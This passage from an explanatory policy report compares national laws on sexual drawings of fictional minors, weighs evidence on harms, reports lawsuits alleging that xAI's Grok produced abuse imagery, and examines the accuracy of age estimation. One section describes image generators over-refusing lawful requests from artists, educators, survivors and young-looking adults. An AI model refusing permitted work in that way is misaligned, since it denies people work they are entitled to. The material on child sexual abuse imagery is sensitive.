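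In practice this is close to the British test. The main difference is that a work can depict a character as 16 through more than her looks, such as a caption or speech bubble, and a reasonable observer would presumably take these into account. The judges didn't say what happens when the caption and the drawing conflict. Since they refused to rely on the maker's intention, a label saying "adult" is unlikely to change the outcome for a picture that plainly shows a child.

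The judges limited the Canadian law in two ways. They read "explicit sexual activity" narrowly, so a picture of teenagers kissing at summer camp isn't covered, and they created an exception for a drawing that a person makes alone and keeps only for private use. In the United States, the court in Anderegg protected possession at home but left the charge of production in place, so Canada gives the solitary artist more protection. The exception probably wouldn't help someone who uses an online image generator, and it wouldn't help the company that runs the generator, because the company makes pictures for other people.

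There is also a defense for work with a legitimate purpose related to art, if it doesn't pose an undue risk of harm to minors. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), as it stood in June 2026, is stricter about mistakes about a character's age. Someone accused of making or publishing an image can't rely on a belief that the character was an adult unless they took "all reasonable steps" to check the person's age and to make sure that the image didn't depict a minor. A drawn character has no age to check, so the second duty is the important one for an anime generator.

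Australian courts have spent more effort on whether a cartoon depicts a person at all. In 2008, Justice Adams of the New South Wales Supreme Court dismissed a Sydney man's appeal against his convictions over sexual cartoons of child characters from *The Simpsons*. The man had argued that the figures departed too far from the human form. According to the passages in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Bizarre Australian Criminal Cases*, the judge held that whether a cartoon depicts a person is "a question of fact and degree" with no clear dividing line. A rabbit with some human characteristics is still a rabbit, and a stick figure probably doesn't depict a person, though it might depict a "representation of a person", which the federal law also covered. The Independent's headline, *Simpsons 'child porn' decision says cartoons are people too*, overstated the result.

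The judge dealt with age more briefly. The television series implied that the two older children were about ten and eight. He thought it would be difficult to give either of them an age without the series, but both still looked under 18 to him. His reasoning shows that a court can be confident about which side of the limit a character's age falls on without being able to name that age.

Whether a drawn character counts as a child can depend on a few words in a statute. In *R v Williams* (2014), the District Court of Queensland considered manga-style characters under a state law that applied to a depiction of "someone" who is, or apparently is, under 16. Judge Devereaux thought that "someone" meant more than a person-like symbol. In his view, a drawing of Homer Simpson may represent the faults of many men, but it doesn't depict someone. He thought it most unlikely that humanoid manga characters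 could qualify, but he hadn't seen the images and would not rule it out.

By then Queensland had replaced "someone" with "a person, or a representation of a person". Both sides accepted that the new wording would cover a cartoon, but the judge declined to apply it to earlier conduct. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 91FB Crimes Act 1900* shows that the federal definition of child abuse material uses the same phrase. The Queensland ruling is therefore not a reliable guide to current Australian law for operators.

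### Realism tests and countries that exclude drawings

In Germany, section 184b of the Criminal Code, which covers children under 14, makes possession a crime only if the material reproduces an actual or realistic event, so possessing an obvious drawing is not an offense under that section. For characters aged 14 to 17, section 184c makes possession a crime only if the material shows an actual event.

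A company is in a different position, because section 184b also forbids distributing or publishing purely fictional material about children under 14, with a lower range of sentences. Supplying material to one other person is an offense only if the material is actual or realistic. An online gallery of generated drawings would therefore run a clearer risk than a service that delivers one picture to the user who requested it. But a court that had never considered an image generator might not accept this distinction.

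Finland's criminal code covers pictures that record a real situation and pictures that a viewer could mistake for a photograph of one. Dutch law covers images of a person "apparently" under 18 who is really or seemingly involved in the conduct shown, and the Dutch Supreme Court has linked seeming involvement to lifelike images. Ordinary anime falls outside both laws. These tests are hard to apply to polished 3D characters with realistic skin and lighting but oversized eyes. A generator can also make a character more photorealistic in small steps, so its operator would have to decide at what point the image no longer counts as a drawing.

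Japan kept manga and anime out of its child pornography law when it made private possession a crime in 2014. The law defines a child as a person under 18. After publishers and artists objected, lawmakers dropped a proposal to study whether manga leads to crimes against children. The law still protects real children depicted in other media, and in 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a conviction over computer graphics based on photographs of real girls.

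A Japanese operator can still commit a crime by distributing drawn material, because Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code forbids distributing obscene drawings, whatever the age of the characters. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a manga publisher's conviction under that article.

Denmark also leaves ordinary drawings out of its ban. A Danish sexology clinic told the government in 2012 that there was no evidence that people who view such drawings are more likely to abuse children. The ban does cover lifelike images of invented children, so in practice Danish law is similar to Finland's.

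The table compares how the tests would apply to an obviously drawn character.

| Test and country | What the court decides | Is a plain drawing covered? | Effect of the age given in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression: United Kingdom | Whether the image mainly gives the impression of a child | Yes, if it is also pornographic and obscene and has the specified content | None in the wording of the act |
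| Impression with context: South Korea | Whether an average person would clearly recognize a minor | Yes | Important evidence, along with clothing and setting |
| Depiction: Canada | Whether a reasonable observer would see a person under 18 | Yes, with exceptions for art and private drawings | Probably relevant if the work shows it |
| Depiction: Australia (federal) | Whether the figure is a person, or a representation of one, who appears to be under 18 | Yes, even with clearly non-human features | Possible support for what the picture shows |
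| Realism: Germany, Finland, Netherlands | Whether the picture shows or resembles a real event | Generally not for possession, but Germany also restricts distribution | Rarely matters, because the style decides first |
| Exclusion: Japan, Denmark | Whether the image shows a real child or, in Denmark, looks as if it does | No, though Japanese obscenity law applies to distribution | None |

### Can anyone prove the age of a person who doesn't exist?

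Poland has had the most direct argument about whether a drawn character's age can be determined. Since 2008, Article 202 § 4b of its Penal Code has punished people who make, distribute or keep pornographic material with a "created or processed" image of a minor. The lawyer Maciej Wrześniewski objected that nobody can confirm the age of the person in such an image, because that person doesn't exist. Maciej Szmit, another critic, agreed and called the provision badly worded. Polish prosecutors replied that a court can appoint anthropologists to determine the age if it is disputed.

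Wrześniewski is right that a drawing has no age of its own for an expert to discover. His objection is serious for a statute that simply says "a minor", but much weaker against an impression test, where prosecutors only have to prove how the character looks. The Korean Supreme Court started from the same premise and for that reason relied on the viewpoint of an average person.

The Polish prosecutors' answer is weak, because anthropologists learn to estimate age from real bodies. The Polish measurements of anime faces described earlier wouldn't let an expert reliably judge whether an individual character is under 18. In England, by contrast, the CPS tells prosecutors that expert evidence about a child's age is inadmissible, because a jury doesn't need an expert's help to judge it. That rule comes from a 1998 case about photographs. Antoniou expects it to apply to drawings too, but he says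 it's unclear how a jury would tell a drawing of a 17-year-old from one of an 18-year-old.

In Poland, prosecutors indicted 152 people under the article between 2009 and 2018, and courts convicted 23 people of violating it as their main offense between 2008 and 2020. The article also covers photographs of children's faces pasted onto adult bodies, and nobody knows how many of the cases, if any, involved drawings, so the figures can't be used to tell how Polish courts judge a drawn character's age.

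New Zealand's censors avoid part of the difficulty by considering the likely effect of a whole work. They ban a publication if it "promotes or supports, or tends to promote or support" the sexual exploitation of children or young people. In December 2004 they banned the anime comedy *Puni Puni Poemy* on this ground, and an appeal failed. In 2021 they allowed it uncut for people aged 16 and over, with an R16 rating.

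The work was the same in both years, so the change came from the people judging it. A publisher can tolerate some of this uncertainty because it can submit a finished work and wait for a ruling, but an image generator produces new pictures constantly, and its operator can't submit each one to a censor. The reversal also gives operators a reason to date and review their legal advice, since a decision from 2004 would have been a poor guide to the same title in 2021.

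### Objections from artists and the replies

South Korea's law met the loudest public opposition, mainly after the legislature extended it to drawn characters in 2011. Open Net Korea's *Development in the Definition of Child Pornography in the Republic of Korea* reports that police investigated 2,224 people in 2012, most of them in their early twenties, for uploading or possessing such material. It attributes the sharp increase mainly to the new definition, which also covered films with adult actors in school uniforms. People who were convicted could be registered as child sex offenders and face limits on employment.

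Global Voices described protests on an online forum with 93,000 members. Some members said the police had treated them as distributors because their file-sharing software uploaded files while they were downloading. Their complaint is more about intent than drawings, but it shows how easily a broad definition can cover people who never thought of themselves as publishers.

Park, a critic quoted in the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *South Korean Child Pornography Law Targets Drawings, Animation* (2013), objected that a cartoonist and a person who films the abuse of a real child both faced a minimum of five years in prison. The objection is strong because even someone who wants the drawings banned can think that abusing a child is far worse. The Korean statute still set the same minimum for producing either kind of material when the Supreme Court ruled in August 2025. British law does distinguish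 between them, with a lower maximum sentence for possessing drawings.

In Britain the argument has been mostly about whether a ban is necessary. Antoniou accepts that the state should punish people for images of real abuse, including drawings that copy it, but objects to a ban on wholly invented characters. When ministers proposed the offense, they said abusers could use the images to groom children and the images could reinforce an abuser's feelings, but they knew of no specific research linking fantasy images to offenses against children. Parliament's human rights committee also doubted that the definition was precise enough for people to know what was illegal.

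Antoniou adds that the Home Office expected very few prosecutions for these images alone, which he finds hard to reconcile with its claim of a "pressing social need". Prosecutors brought 21 such charges to a first hearing in 2010–11 and 179 in 2011–12. Courts convicted nobody in 2010 and six people in 2011. He warns that a conviction rate can't be calculated from these figures because the two sets count different things. Low use weakens the claim that the police urgently needed the law, but it doesn't prove the law is pointless, since the law may deter people.

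He proposed a defense for people who can prove that an image is fabricated and shows no real child. This made some sense when a defendant might have had to prove it by demonstrating skill with graphics software. Today the defense would exempt most AI-generated anime, and a saved prompt could perhaps be enough proof. Governments that want to restrict virtual CSAM are therefore unlikely to adopt it.

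The governments mainly reply that they are trying to prevent future harm, even if a particular picture has no victim. The Korean Supreme Court said this was the purpose of the 2011 extension, because legislators feared that watching such material could lead people to commit crimes against children. The Canadian court held that Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not scientific proof. In Britain, the police and children's welfare organizations pressed for the offense after officers increasingly found drawings alongside photographs of real abuse. Lighthouse, a Japanese anti-trafficking charity, argues that sexual manga about children can help abusers groom victims and encourages people to accept abuse.

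Governments also point to exceptions that protect serious work. British officials said that works of artistic or historical merit would fall outside the offense because it requires a pornographic purpose. But an artist may have to go through a trial to benefit from such an exception, as with Miller's exception for serious value. Polish prosecutors charged a painter over works he described as a protest against abuse by priests. A court-appointed art historian considered the works art, not pornography. The judges disagreed with her about the content and acquitted him only because prosecutors had not proved the necessary intent.

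### Laws that are changing

Brazil's 2026 amendment uses the words "real or fictitious", which in their ordinary meaning remove any need for an actual child. An operator can therefore no longer assume that an invented character is outside the law. But a photorealistic image of an invented child is also fictitious, so the phrase alone doesn't establish that the law covers every manga drawing, or how a court should judge a drawn character's age. Until Brazilian courts decide, the cautious reading is that sexual drawings of characters who are clearly minors are illegal there.

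A 2011 European Union directive requires most member states to criminalize "realistic images" of children in sexual conduct, and countries may go further. In February 2024, the European Commission proposed a replacement that extended the definition to realistic "reproductions or representations", chiefly to cover deepfakes and other AI-generated material. The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in June 2025, called for criminalizing AI systems designed mainly to produce such material.

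The proposed definition kept the word "realistic", so it wouldn't require Germany or Finland to ban possession of ordinary anime. A directive sets only a minimum, though, and each member state writes its own offense. A country could still ban possession, so an operator will still need to check national laws.

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offense to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. Its obvious target is a generator specially trained for this purpose, rather than a general-purpose one. The government later added a way to authorize safety testing of models. The bill leaves the impression test in the 2009 act in place. That test also matters to online platforms, because the Online Safety Act 2023 requires them to deal with illegal content covered by the 2009 offense.

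### What a service with users in many countries can do

No single law is the strictest in every respect, so a company can't simply pick one to follow everywhere, although a single standard would be easy to explain to users and would need only one set of checks. The British test disregards a typed claim that a childlike character is an adult, while the Korean test can treat a mature-looking character as a minor because of her school and her story. The version of Korean law that the court applied in 2019 also had a higher age limit. It protected people under 19, except those who would turn 19 during that calendar year, so a schoolgirl of 18 could count as a minor.

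To satisfy all of these laws, the company would have to refuse sexual images of any character who looks like a minor and any character whose source material makes her one, including some 18-year-old students. Even the strictest of these laws combined wouldn't require it to refuse every youthful-looking adult with large eyes and a small chin, because a British jury must find that the predominant impression is of a child, and a Korean judge must find the character clearly recognizable as a minor.

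The company could instead vary its rule by country. Users in Japan could then make drawings that users in Britain could not, and the company would block less lawful work. But it would need to know where each user is, and to maintain and test a separate rule for every market. Users also travel and send pictures abroad, and in Canada, importing or even viewing illegal material can be a crime. An American company would gain little from a lenient rule for Denmark or Japan, since producing and sending obscene images from the United States can still break federal law.

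Most companies would do better to set one standard of their own and use national law only to add restrictions, such as South Korea's higher age limit. In every country, the company would refuse sexual images of characters who look like minors or are minors in the source work. This would block some pictures that are legal in Japan or Denmark, but the company wouldn't have to predict what a jury in each country would find obscene, and its reviewers in different offices could apply the same rule.

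The company would also have evidence to show a court. In the Korean case of May 2019, the operator of a file-sharing site was guilty of aiding the offense because he knew that users might post such material and tolerated it. When the November case returned to the Suwon District Court, the judges agreed that the animation was illegal but acquitted the operator of the child-protection charge. He had let users report suspicious files at any time and had used technical measures to detect them. He still had to pay a fine of 5 million won for helping to distribute obscene material.

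## The harms a rule should prevent and the evidence for each

Governments that ban sexual drawings of children mostly argue that the bans protect real children, and courts have disagreed about how much proof governments need. A company writing its own rule needs to know which harms a refusal would prevent, because every refusal also has a downside. Some of the claimed harms fall on a particular real child, while others depend on what a viewer might do later, and there is much less evidence for those.

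### What the current figures count

Two organizations publish many of the best-known figures. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts find sexual images of children online and work to get them removed. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American organization whose CyberTipline takes reports from technology companies and the public.

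The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, but the total rose by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images must have fallen by about a third. The true numbers may be higher, because analysts label a file as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates it.

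NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of them after detecting possible abuse images in training datasets, and its reports contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* excludes Amazon's reports and sorts the remaining 400,000 or so by how people used AI.

| Organization | What it counted in 2025 | Number |
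|---|---|---|
| IWF | Realistic AI-generated images | 4,586 |
| IWF | Realistic AI-generated videos | 3,443 |
| IWF | Illegal AI-generated images that don't look photographic, such as cartoons | 81 |
| NCMEC | Reports from Amazon about training data | More than 1.1 million |
| NCMEC | Other reports about training data | More than 12,000 |
| NCMEC | Users applying AI to an existing abuse file without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
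| NCMEC | Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to make abuse images | More than 30,000 |
| NCMEC | Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| NCMEC | Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| NCMEC | AI-related reports that don't explain how AI was used | More than 200,000 |

The IWF counts drawings separately because British law treats them separately. The figure of 81 comes from the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. It covers only images that reached the charity's analysts and met the legal definition, so it doesn't indicate how many such drawings people make. NCMEC's categories don't separate drawings from realistic images. Neither set of figures is therefore evidence of a large or growing problem with AI-generated anime.

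### Sexual images made from a real child's likeness

The clearest harm occurs when someone uses a generator to turn an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual image. NCMEC says investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Sometimes the offender is a classmate. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and Interpol, cited by the IWF, found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

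British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

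Offenders also make new images of children whose abuse was recorded years ago. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders share AI models trained on the images of her abuse. In a 2017 Canadian survey of survivors whose abuse had been recorded, nearly 70% said they constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognize them, and 30% said this had already happened.

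That survey predates modern image generators, so it is only indirect evidence about synthetic images. In their review *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) say it isn't yet clear whether these images cause a distinct pattern of trauma, although they are almost certain that the known harms of circulating abuse images will continue. They argue firmly against treating the material as harmless, which makes their admission of uncertainty more credible.

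Many of these pictures are made without anyone abusing the child, but they still humiliate the child, who has to live among people who may have seen them. Some of those people may believe the pictures are real.

Turning the picture into a drawing removes that last part of the harm but may leave the rest. Classmates can recognize a girl from her hair, her glasses or a caption with her name, though a drawing could be too loose for anyone to recognize her. There seems to be no research comparing how victims experience drawn and photographic versions. Operators don't need to wait for that research before refusing to make sexual versions of uploaded photographs of children, because they can tell that the picture comes from a real person and the refusal hardly affects legitimate users.

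### The lawsuits against xAI

Survivors and teenagers have begun to sue the companies that make image generators. On August 26, 2026, a survivor identified as Jane Doe 1 sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. She alleges that its chatbot, Grok, used decades-old images of her abuse to generate new abusive material, according to *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (AFP, The Star, 2026). She also alleges that xAI designed Grok to turn photographs of identifiable people into sexual content and published the results on X.

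The complaint also accuses xAI of adding images of her to its datasets and ignoring standard safeguards, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a further allegation, that the company trains Grok on its own abusive outputs. The plaintiff wants to represent a class that could include thousands of minors and has asked the court to order xAI to destroy the material, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). These are allegations, not court findings.

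xAI had gone to court itself a month earlier, when it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to generate CSAM. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was at the same time facing suits that argued the opposite, namely that xAI was responsible for what Grok made.

Three Tennessee teenagers filed one of those suits, and plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined it in July, according to Michigan Public (2026). The suit accuses xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, and Stability AI of providing tools that people used to make sexually explicit images of children. It also alleges that SpaceXAI didn't give the authorities enough information about a suspected offender.

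### Abuse images in training data

A generator's training data can also include images of real victims. In 2023, a researcher found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a widely used dataset of five billion captioned images. The dataset's makers removed the links they knew of in 2024, but early versions of Stable Diffusion had already been trained on data that included some illegal images. Amazon's reports to NCMEC suggest that the problem was not limited to one dataset, though the reports concern suspected material and can include the same image many times.

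It is hard to say how much abuse images in the training data contribute to any particular output. A model trained without them may still be able to produce sexual images of children by combining what it learned from family photographs and from sexual images of adults. Such an output therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from abuse images. But the survivors have a grievance whether or not those images affected the output, because a company copied a record of their abuse to build a product.

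Judge Lee suggested that demand for training images could feed a market for real CSAM. The IWF offers some support for this, because its analysts have seen offenders exchange collections of real abuse images for building their own models. But this evidence is about people who build models to generate abuse images, and it doesn't show that a customer who uses a commercial anime generator adds to the demand.

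This harm comes with every image the model makes, even a landscape, so restricting what users may request doesn't fix it. The company has to address it when selecting and filtering the training data.

### Grooming and blackmail

Some abusers show children sexual images to persuade them that abuse is normal. The Anderegg opinion, reproduced by Law.co, calls this well known and cites three federal appeals cases. It also cites Congress's 1996 finding that the risk is "the same" with computer-generated images. That finding was a judgment about images that looked real, and Congress had no data on how often abusers used drawings.

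Drawings may work as well as photographs here, because the abuser only needs the child to accept what the picture seems to show, and children are used to learning from cartoons. An image generator's refusals probably reduce this harm only a little, since an abuser who can't get a picture from one service may use existing pornography. But refusals do stop the company from supplying the material itself.

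Blackmail with a generated image works only if other people might believe the image is real. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender generated one to use as a threat. Among reports of financial sexual extortion where the tactics could be identified, 11% involved fabricated sexual images of the child, according to research by NCMEC and the child-safety group Thorn that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite. An obvious anime drawing is poorly suited to blackmail, but someone could still use it to bully a child at school.

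### Investigators' time

When a generated image looks like a photograph, the police may search for a child who doesn't exist, which delays help for a real one. The IWF says its analysts can often recognize an AI image only because they know the victim and that the event shown never happened. NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent the reports labeled only about 11,000, so NCMEC did most of the sorting.

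Neither organization gives a figure for hours lost or rescues delayed, so it is unclear how much time this takes from real cases. AI-generated images made up about 1% of the child sexual abuse images that the IWF acted on in 2025, but they could account for more than 1% of the work, because a new image of an unknown child takes far more effort than one that software recognizes automatically.

A drawing made from a photograph of real abuse can slow an investigation, a problem that ordinary anime doesn't create. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that AI editing can erase details investigators use to identify a child or a location. Converting the whole picture into a cartoon would presumably erase more. An operator that refuses to make sexual versions of uploaded photographs in any style would refuse these drawings too.

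### Does fictional material encourage abuse or replace it?

Most of the direct harms don't apply to a plain drawing of an invented child, so the argument is mainly about how the drawing affects the viewer. Such drawings might strengthen a sexual interest in children and weaken a person's inhibitions. They might instead satisfy someone who would otherwise look for real CSAM or a child to abuse, or they might not change anyone's behavior. The effect could also differ from person to person, and a single overall answer would then hide both the harm and the benefit.

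In 2010 Denmark's justice ministry said it would ask experts, including the sexology clinic at Copenhagen's Rigshospitalet, whether unrealistic fictional images could lead people to abuse children (Justitsministeriet, 2010). The clinic's 2012 finding that there was no evidence of this, mentioned earlier, concerned the use of such images "alone". The headline of CPH Post's *cartoon paedophilia harmless* (2012) went further than the finding. The clinic hadn't run an experiment or followed a group of readers, and a lack of evidence of danger doesn't show that the images are safe. The word "alone" also leaves open the possibility that drawings add to the risk in someone who already has other risk factors.

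The clinic returned to the question in 2017, when politicians were debating a ban on childlike sex dolls. Two of its staff, Mogensen and Bengtson, told a parliamentary committee in a presentation, *Lovforslag om forbud mod børnesexdukker*, that there were still no studies that answered it directly. The clinic's staff treat offenders, and they made a sensible guess by analogy with research on pornography and violent games. They suggested that fictional material may help some people avoid offending but may keep the interest alive in others, including some with previous convictions.

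Newer work hasn't filled the gap. *Banning Childlike Sex Dolls/Sex Dolls that Appear as Children* (Hendriks-Lundh, 2023) identifies a 2022 study by Harper and Lievesley as the first empirical research on the psychology and risk of people who own such dolls. The study found that the dolls served a function for their owners. But findings about dolls may not apply to drawings, and a study of owners can't establish what they would have done without a doll.

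Most other research concerns people who use real CSAM. In a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children, 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact. A second study by the group's researchers found that people who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact.

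The IWF treats this research as showing a clear link between viewing and offending. The numbers are alarming and a good reason to take users of real CSAM seriously. However, the respondents were anonymous volunteers describing their own behavior, and people with a stronger sexual interest in children may view more CSAM and seek more contact with children. The surveys also had no questions about what happens to someone who looks only at drawings.

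### Why convictions and crime trends can't settle it

The Anderegg opinion quotes findings from the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines. The findings seem to support different conclusions. In a 2021 report, the Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offense. In 2012, it had written that, according to most research, viewing such material doesn't cause people to commit sex offenses "in the absence of other risk factors".

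The two findings don't conflict, because the first only describes people who were caught and doesn't establish cause. Suppose 10,000 people view illegal images and 200 of them also abuse children. If the police catch half of the abusers, perhaps because a victim comes forward, and 1% of everyone else, they will arrest 100 abusers and 98 others. About half of the people convicted will be abusers, although only 2% of viewers are. These numbers are invented, but any sample of convicted offenders can be distorted in this way. Such a sample also can't show whether the images came before the abuse, or whether the same interest led to both.

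People who think drawings are harmless, or even helpful, often cite Japan. The anthropologist Patrick Galbraith has pointed out that recorded sexual abuse of minors there fell after sexual manga about young characters began to spread in the 1960s and 1970s. He concludes that such images don't necessarily influence crime. The decline is good evidence against the claim that manga inevitably produces a wave of abuse, but it doesn't show that manga reduced abuse or that it had no effect.

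Many other things changed in Japan over those decades, such as the number of children, how families lived and how willing victims were to go to the police. If these changes alone would have cut abuse by 40%, and manga raised it by 5% above what it would otherwise have been, abuse would still have fallen by 37%, and nobody could detect the increase from the national totals. Campaigners on the other side face the same difficulty when they cite Tsutomu Miyazaki, a Japanese child murderer, because one man's crimes can't show how a type of picture affects its other readers.

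Ó Ciardha and colleagues raise a similar objection to studies that link wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual crime. Those studies rely on naturally occurring changes, in which nobody controlled who saw the material.

Researchers can't run the randomized trial that would solve this problem, because no ethics board would let them give people such material to see whether they abuse children. A study could improve on the existing ones by following people for years, starting before any of them had offended, and recording their use of drawn and real material separately. Researchers could also compare regions before and after only one of them changed its law, but a new law may change how often people report crimes as well as how often they commit them.

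### The argument over who has to prove it

Because the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof matters. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that the claim that AI CSAM is harmless needs extraordinary evidence. They reject the comparison with supervised drug programs, in which staff control the dose, because people use AI-generated material alone and without limits, often while involved in online groups that excuse abuse. They accept that some carefully controlled synthetic material, different from today's AI CSAM, might help some people avoid offending, if research supported it.

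Their case is strongest for photorealistic images. Several of their main points, including the use of real children's likenesses and the burden on the police, hardly apply to a drawing of an invented character. Their remaining point is the risk of escalation, which they support mostly with studies of real CSAM.

Civil libertarians place the burden of proof on those who want to extend the criminal law. When the Danish report came out, Jacob Mchangama of the think tank Cepos welcomed it as a reason not to extend the law. A year later the Danish Ministry of Justice took the same position, noting that no studies even suggested that possessing unrealistic fictional images contributes to abuse (Justitsministeriet, 2013). Danish politicians later reversed the burden of proof for dolls, deciding that children should have the benefit of the doubt. Hendriks-Lundh observes that no new research had prompted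 the change.

The state should need good evidence before it imprisons someone, but a company needs much less to decline to draw a picture. A company can reasonably refuse sexual images of characters who are clearly children because the images carry legal risk and might be used in grooming, and because little of value is lost by refusing them. It shouldn't tell its users that anime has been scientifically shown to cause abuse. An unproven risk also doesn't justify refusing every character with large eyes, because the value lost grows quickly as the rule widens.

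### What it costs to refuse too much

These refusals affect artists first. A manga about a married couple, for example, may call for a wife drawn in the genre's usual style. If the generator refuses to show her in a nightdress but accepts her husband without a shirt, the artist has to redraw her to look older or use another tool. A studio can absorb a few such refusals, but a freelancer with a deadline may lose the job.

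Filters that refuse too much hurt young readers by limiting what other people can make for them. *It's Perfectly Normal*, an American book about puberty for readers aged ten and up, uses cartoons to explain how bodies change. A filter that treats a child's body as sexual will block teachers and nurses who want similar pictures. A company may still decide to refuse all nude images of children, since a teacher can use a published diagram. It has less justification for refusing a picture of a first kiss at a school dance, or a drawing that teaches a seven-year-old which kinds of touching to tell an adult about.

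Survivors who draw their own stories have a stronger claim. The cartoonist Phoebe Gloeckner based the stories in *A Child's Life* (1998), some of which include abuse, on her own early years. A generator would refuse some panels of such a book under almost any rule, and the artist could still draw them by hand. But most of such a story isn't sexual. It may show a frightened girl on a staircase, a mother who doesn't listen, or a woman giving evidence in court twenty years later. A filter that reacts to the word "abuse" and a child in the same request would refuse all of these, and people who can't draw would have no easy substitute.

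Wrongful refusals also harm adults who look young. A short woman of 30 may ask for an anime picture of herself kissing her husband and be told that the request appears to involve a minor. This refusal protects no child and treats her marriage as suspect because of her body. Adults with growth disorders could get the same answer repeatedly.

An overly strict rule can also harm the children it is meant to protect. American companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, which says that more than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked the information needed to determine where the offense took place. If a company reported users every time its filter mistook a drawn adult for a child, analysts would have to sort through those reports too, and would have less time for reports that involve a real child.

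## How accurately age can be judged in photographs and photorealistic generated images

A company that refuses sexual images of people who look under 18 needs a way to judge how old they look. Photographs of real people are the best test of how well software and human reviewers do this, because researchers can check each person's true age. A drawing leaves out much of what a photograph records, so the accuracy achieved on photographs is probably close to the best a company can expect with anime.

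### How an age estimator learns and how researchers score it

An age estimator is software that gives an age or age band for a face or body in an image. Most are neural networks trained on photographs of people of known age. During training, the network estimates an age for each face and is adjusted slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of faces, it can estimate the age of someone whose photographs it wasn't trained on. In a working system, other software first finds the face, and a final step compares the estimated age with a limit, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining facial age estimation*.

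The usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average gap in years between the estimated age and the actual age, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low. For N photographs:

MAE = (1/N) × the sum of |estimated age − actual age|

If an estimator judges a girl of 16 to be 19 and a woman of 24 to be 23, the errors are three years and one year, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is two years.

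Only the error about the girl changes whether someone is classified as an adult, but the MAE doesn't reflect this. A three-year error about a 40-year-old man would count just as much, although he would still be classified as an adult. Researchers therefore also count how many minors the software classifies as adults and how many adults it classifies as minors. In an image generator, the first kind of error can lead to a missed case and the second to a wrongful refusal.

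### Why a small average error leaves many mistakes near 18

Suppose an estimator has an MAE of 2.5 years and its errors follow a bell curve around each person's true age. It would judge about 37% of people aged exactly 17 to be 18 or older, and about 10% of people aged exactly 14. It would also judge about 26% of people aged exactly 20 to be minors, but only about 1% of those aged 25. These percentages come from a calculation, not a test, and real errors are often lopsided.

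An average error of 2.5 years is therefore small enough to separate children from middle-aged people, but too large to separate 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds reliably. The error rate measured at the 18 boundary also depends heavily on the mix of ages in the test. A developer could report very few mistakes there by testing the software on toddlers and people in their forties.

### What NIST has found

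The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs the main public test of age-estimation software. Developers submit their software, and NIST applies it to about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST doesn't release the photographs, so developers can't train on them.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, covering 33 algorithms as of its August 2025 update. For people aged 18 to 24 in photographs from immigration offices, the MAE ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm, made by Regula, to 5.9 years for the worst. The 2.5 years in the calculation above is therefore close to what the better algorithms achieve with good photographs.

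Automated age estimation has improved fairly slowly. On the same set of visa photographs, the best mean absolute error (MAE) fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years a decade later, even though neural networks improved greatly in that time. Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove, because two people born on the same day can look several years apart.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the pictures. An algorithm from Brno University of Technology had an MAE of 2.8 years for young adults in arrest photographs and 10.5 years in visa photographs. NIST's rankings of algorithms also change with image resolution, the age threshold and how much weight each age gets, according to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026). An operator can't assume that a published error figure applies to its own images.

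Two photographs of the same person can produce different age estimates. NIST tested age-estimation algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000 in nearly the same pose. From one day's photograph to the next, the estimates changed by an average of about one to three years, depending on the algorithm. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates also changed when he talked, smiled or frowned. An algorithm could therefore estimate that an invented woman is under 18 in one generated image and over 18 in a nearly identical one.

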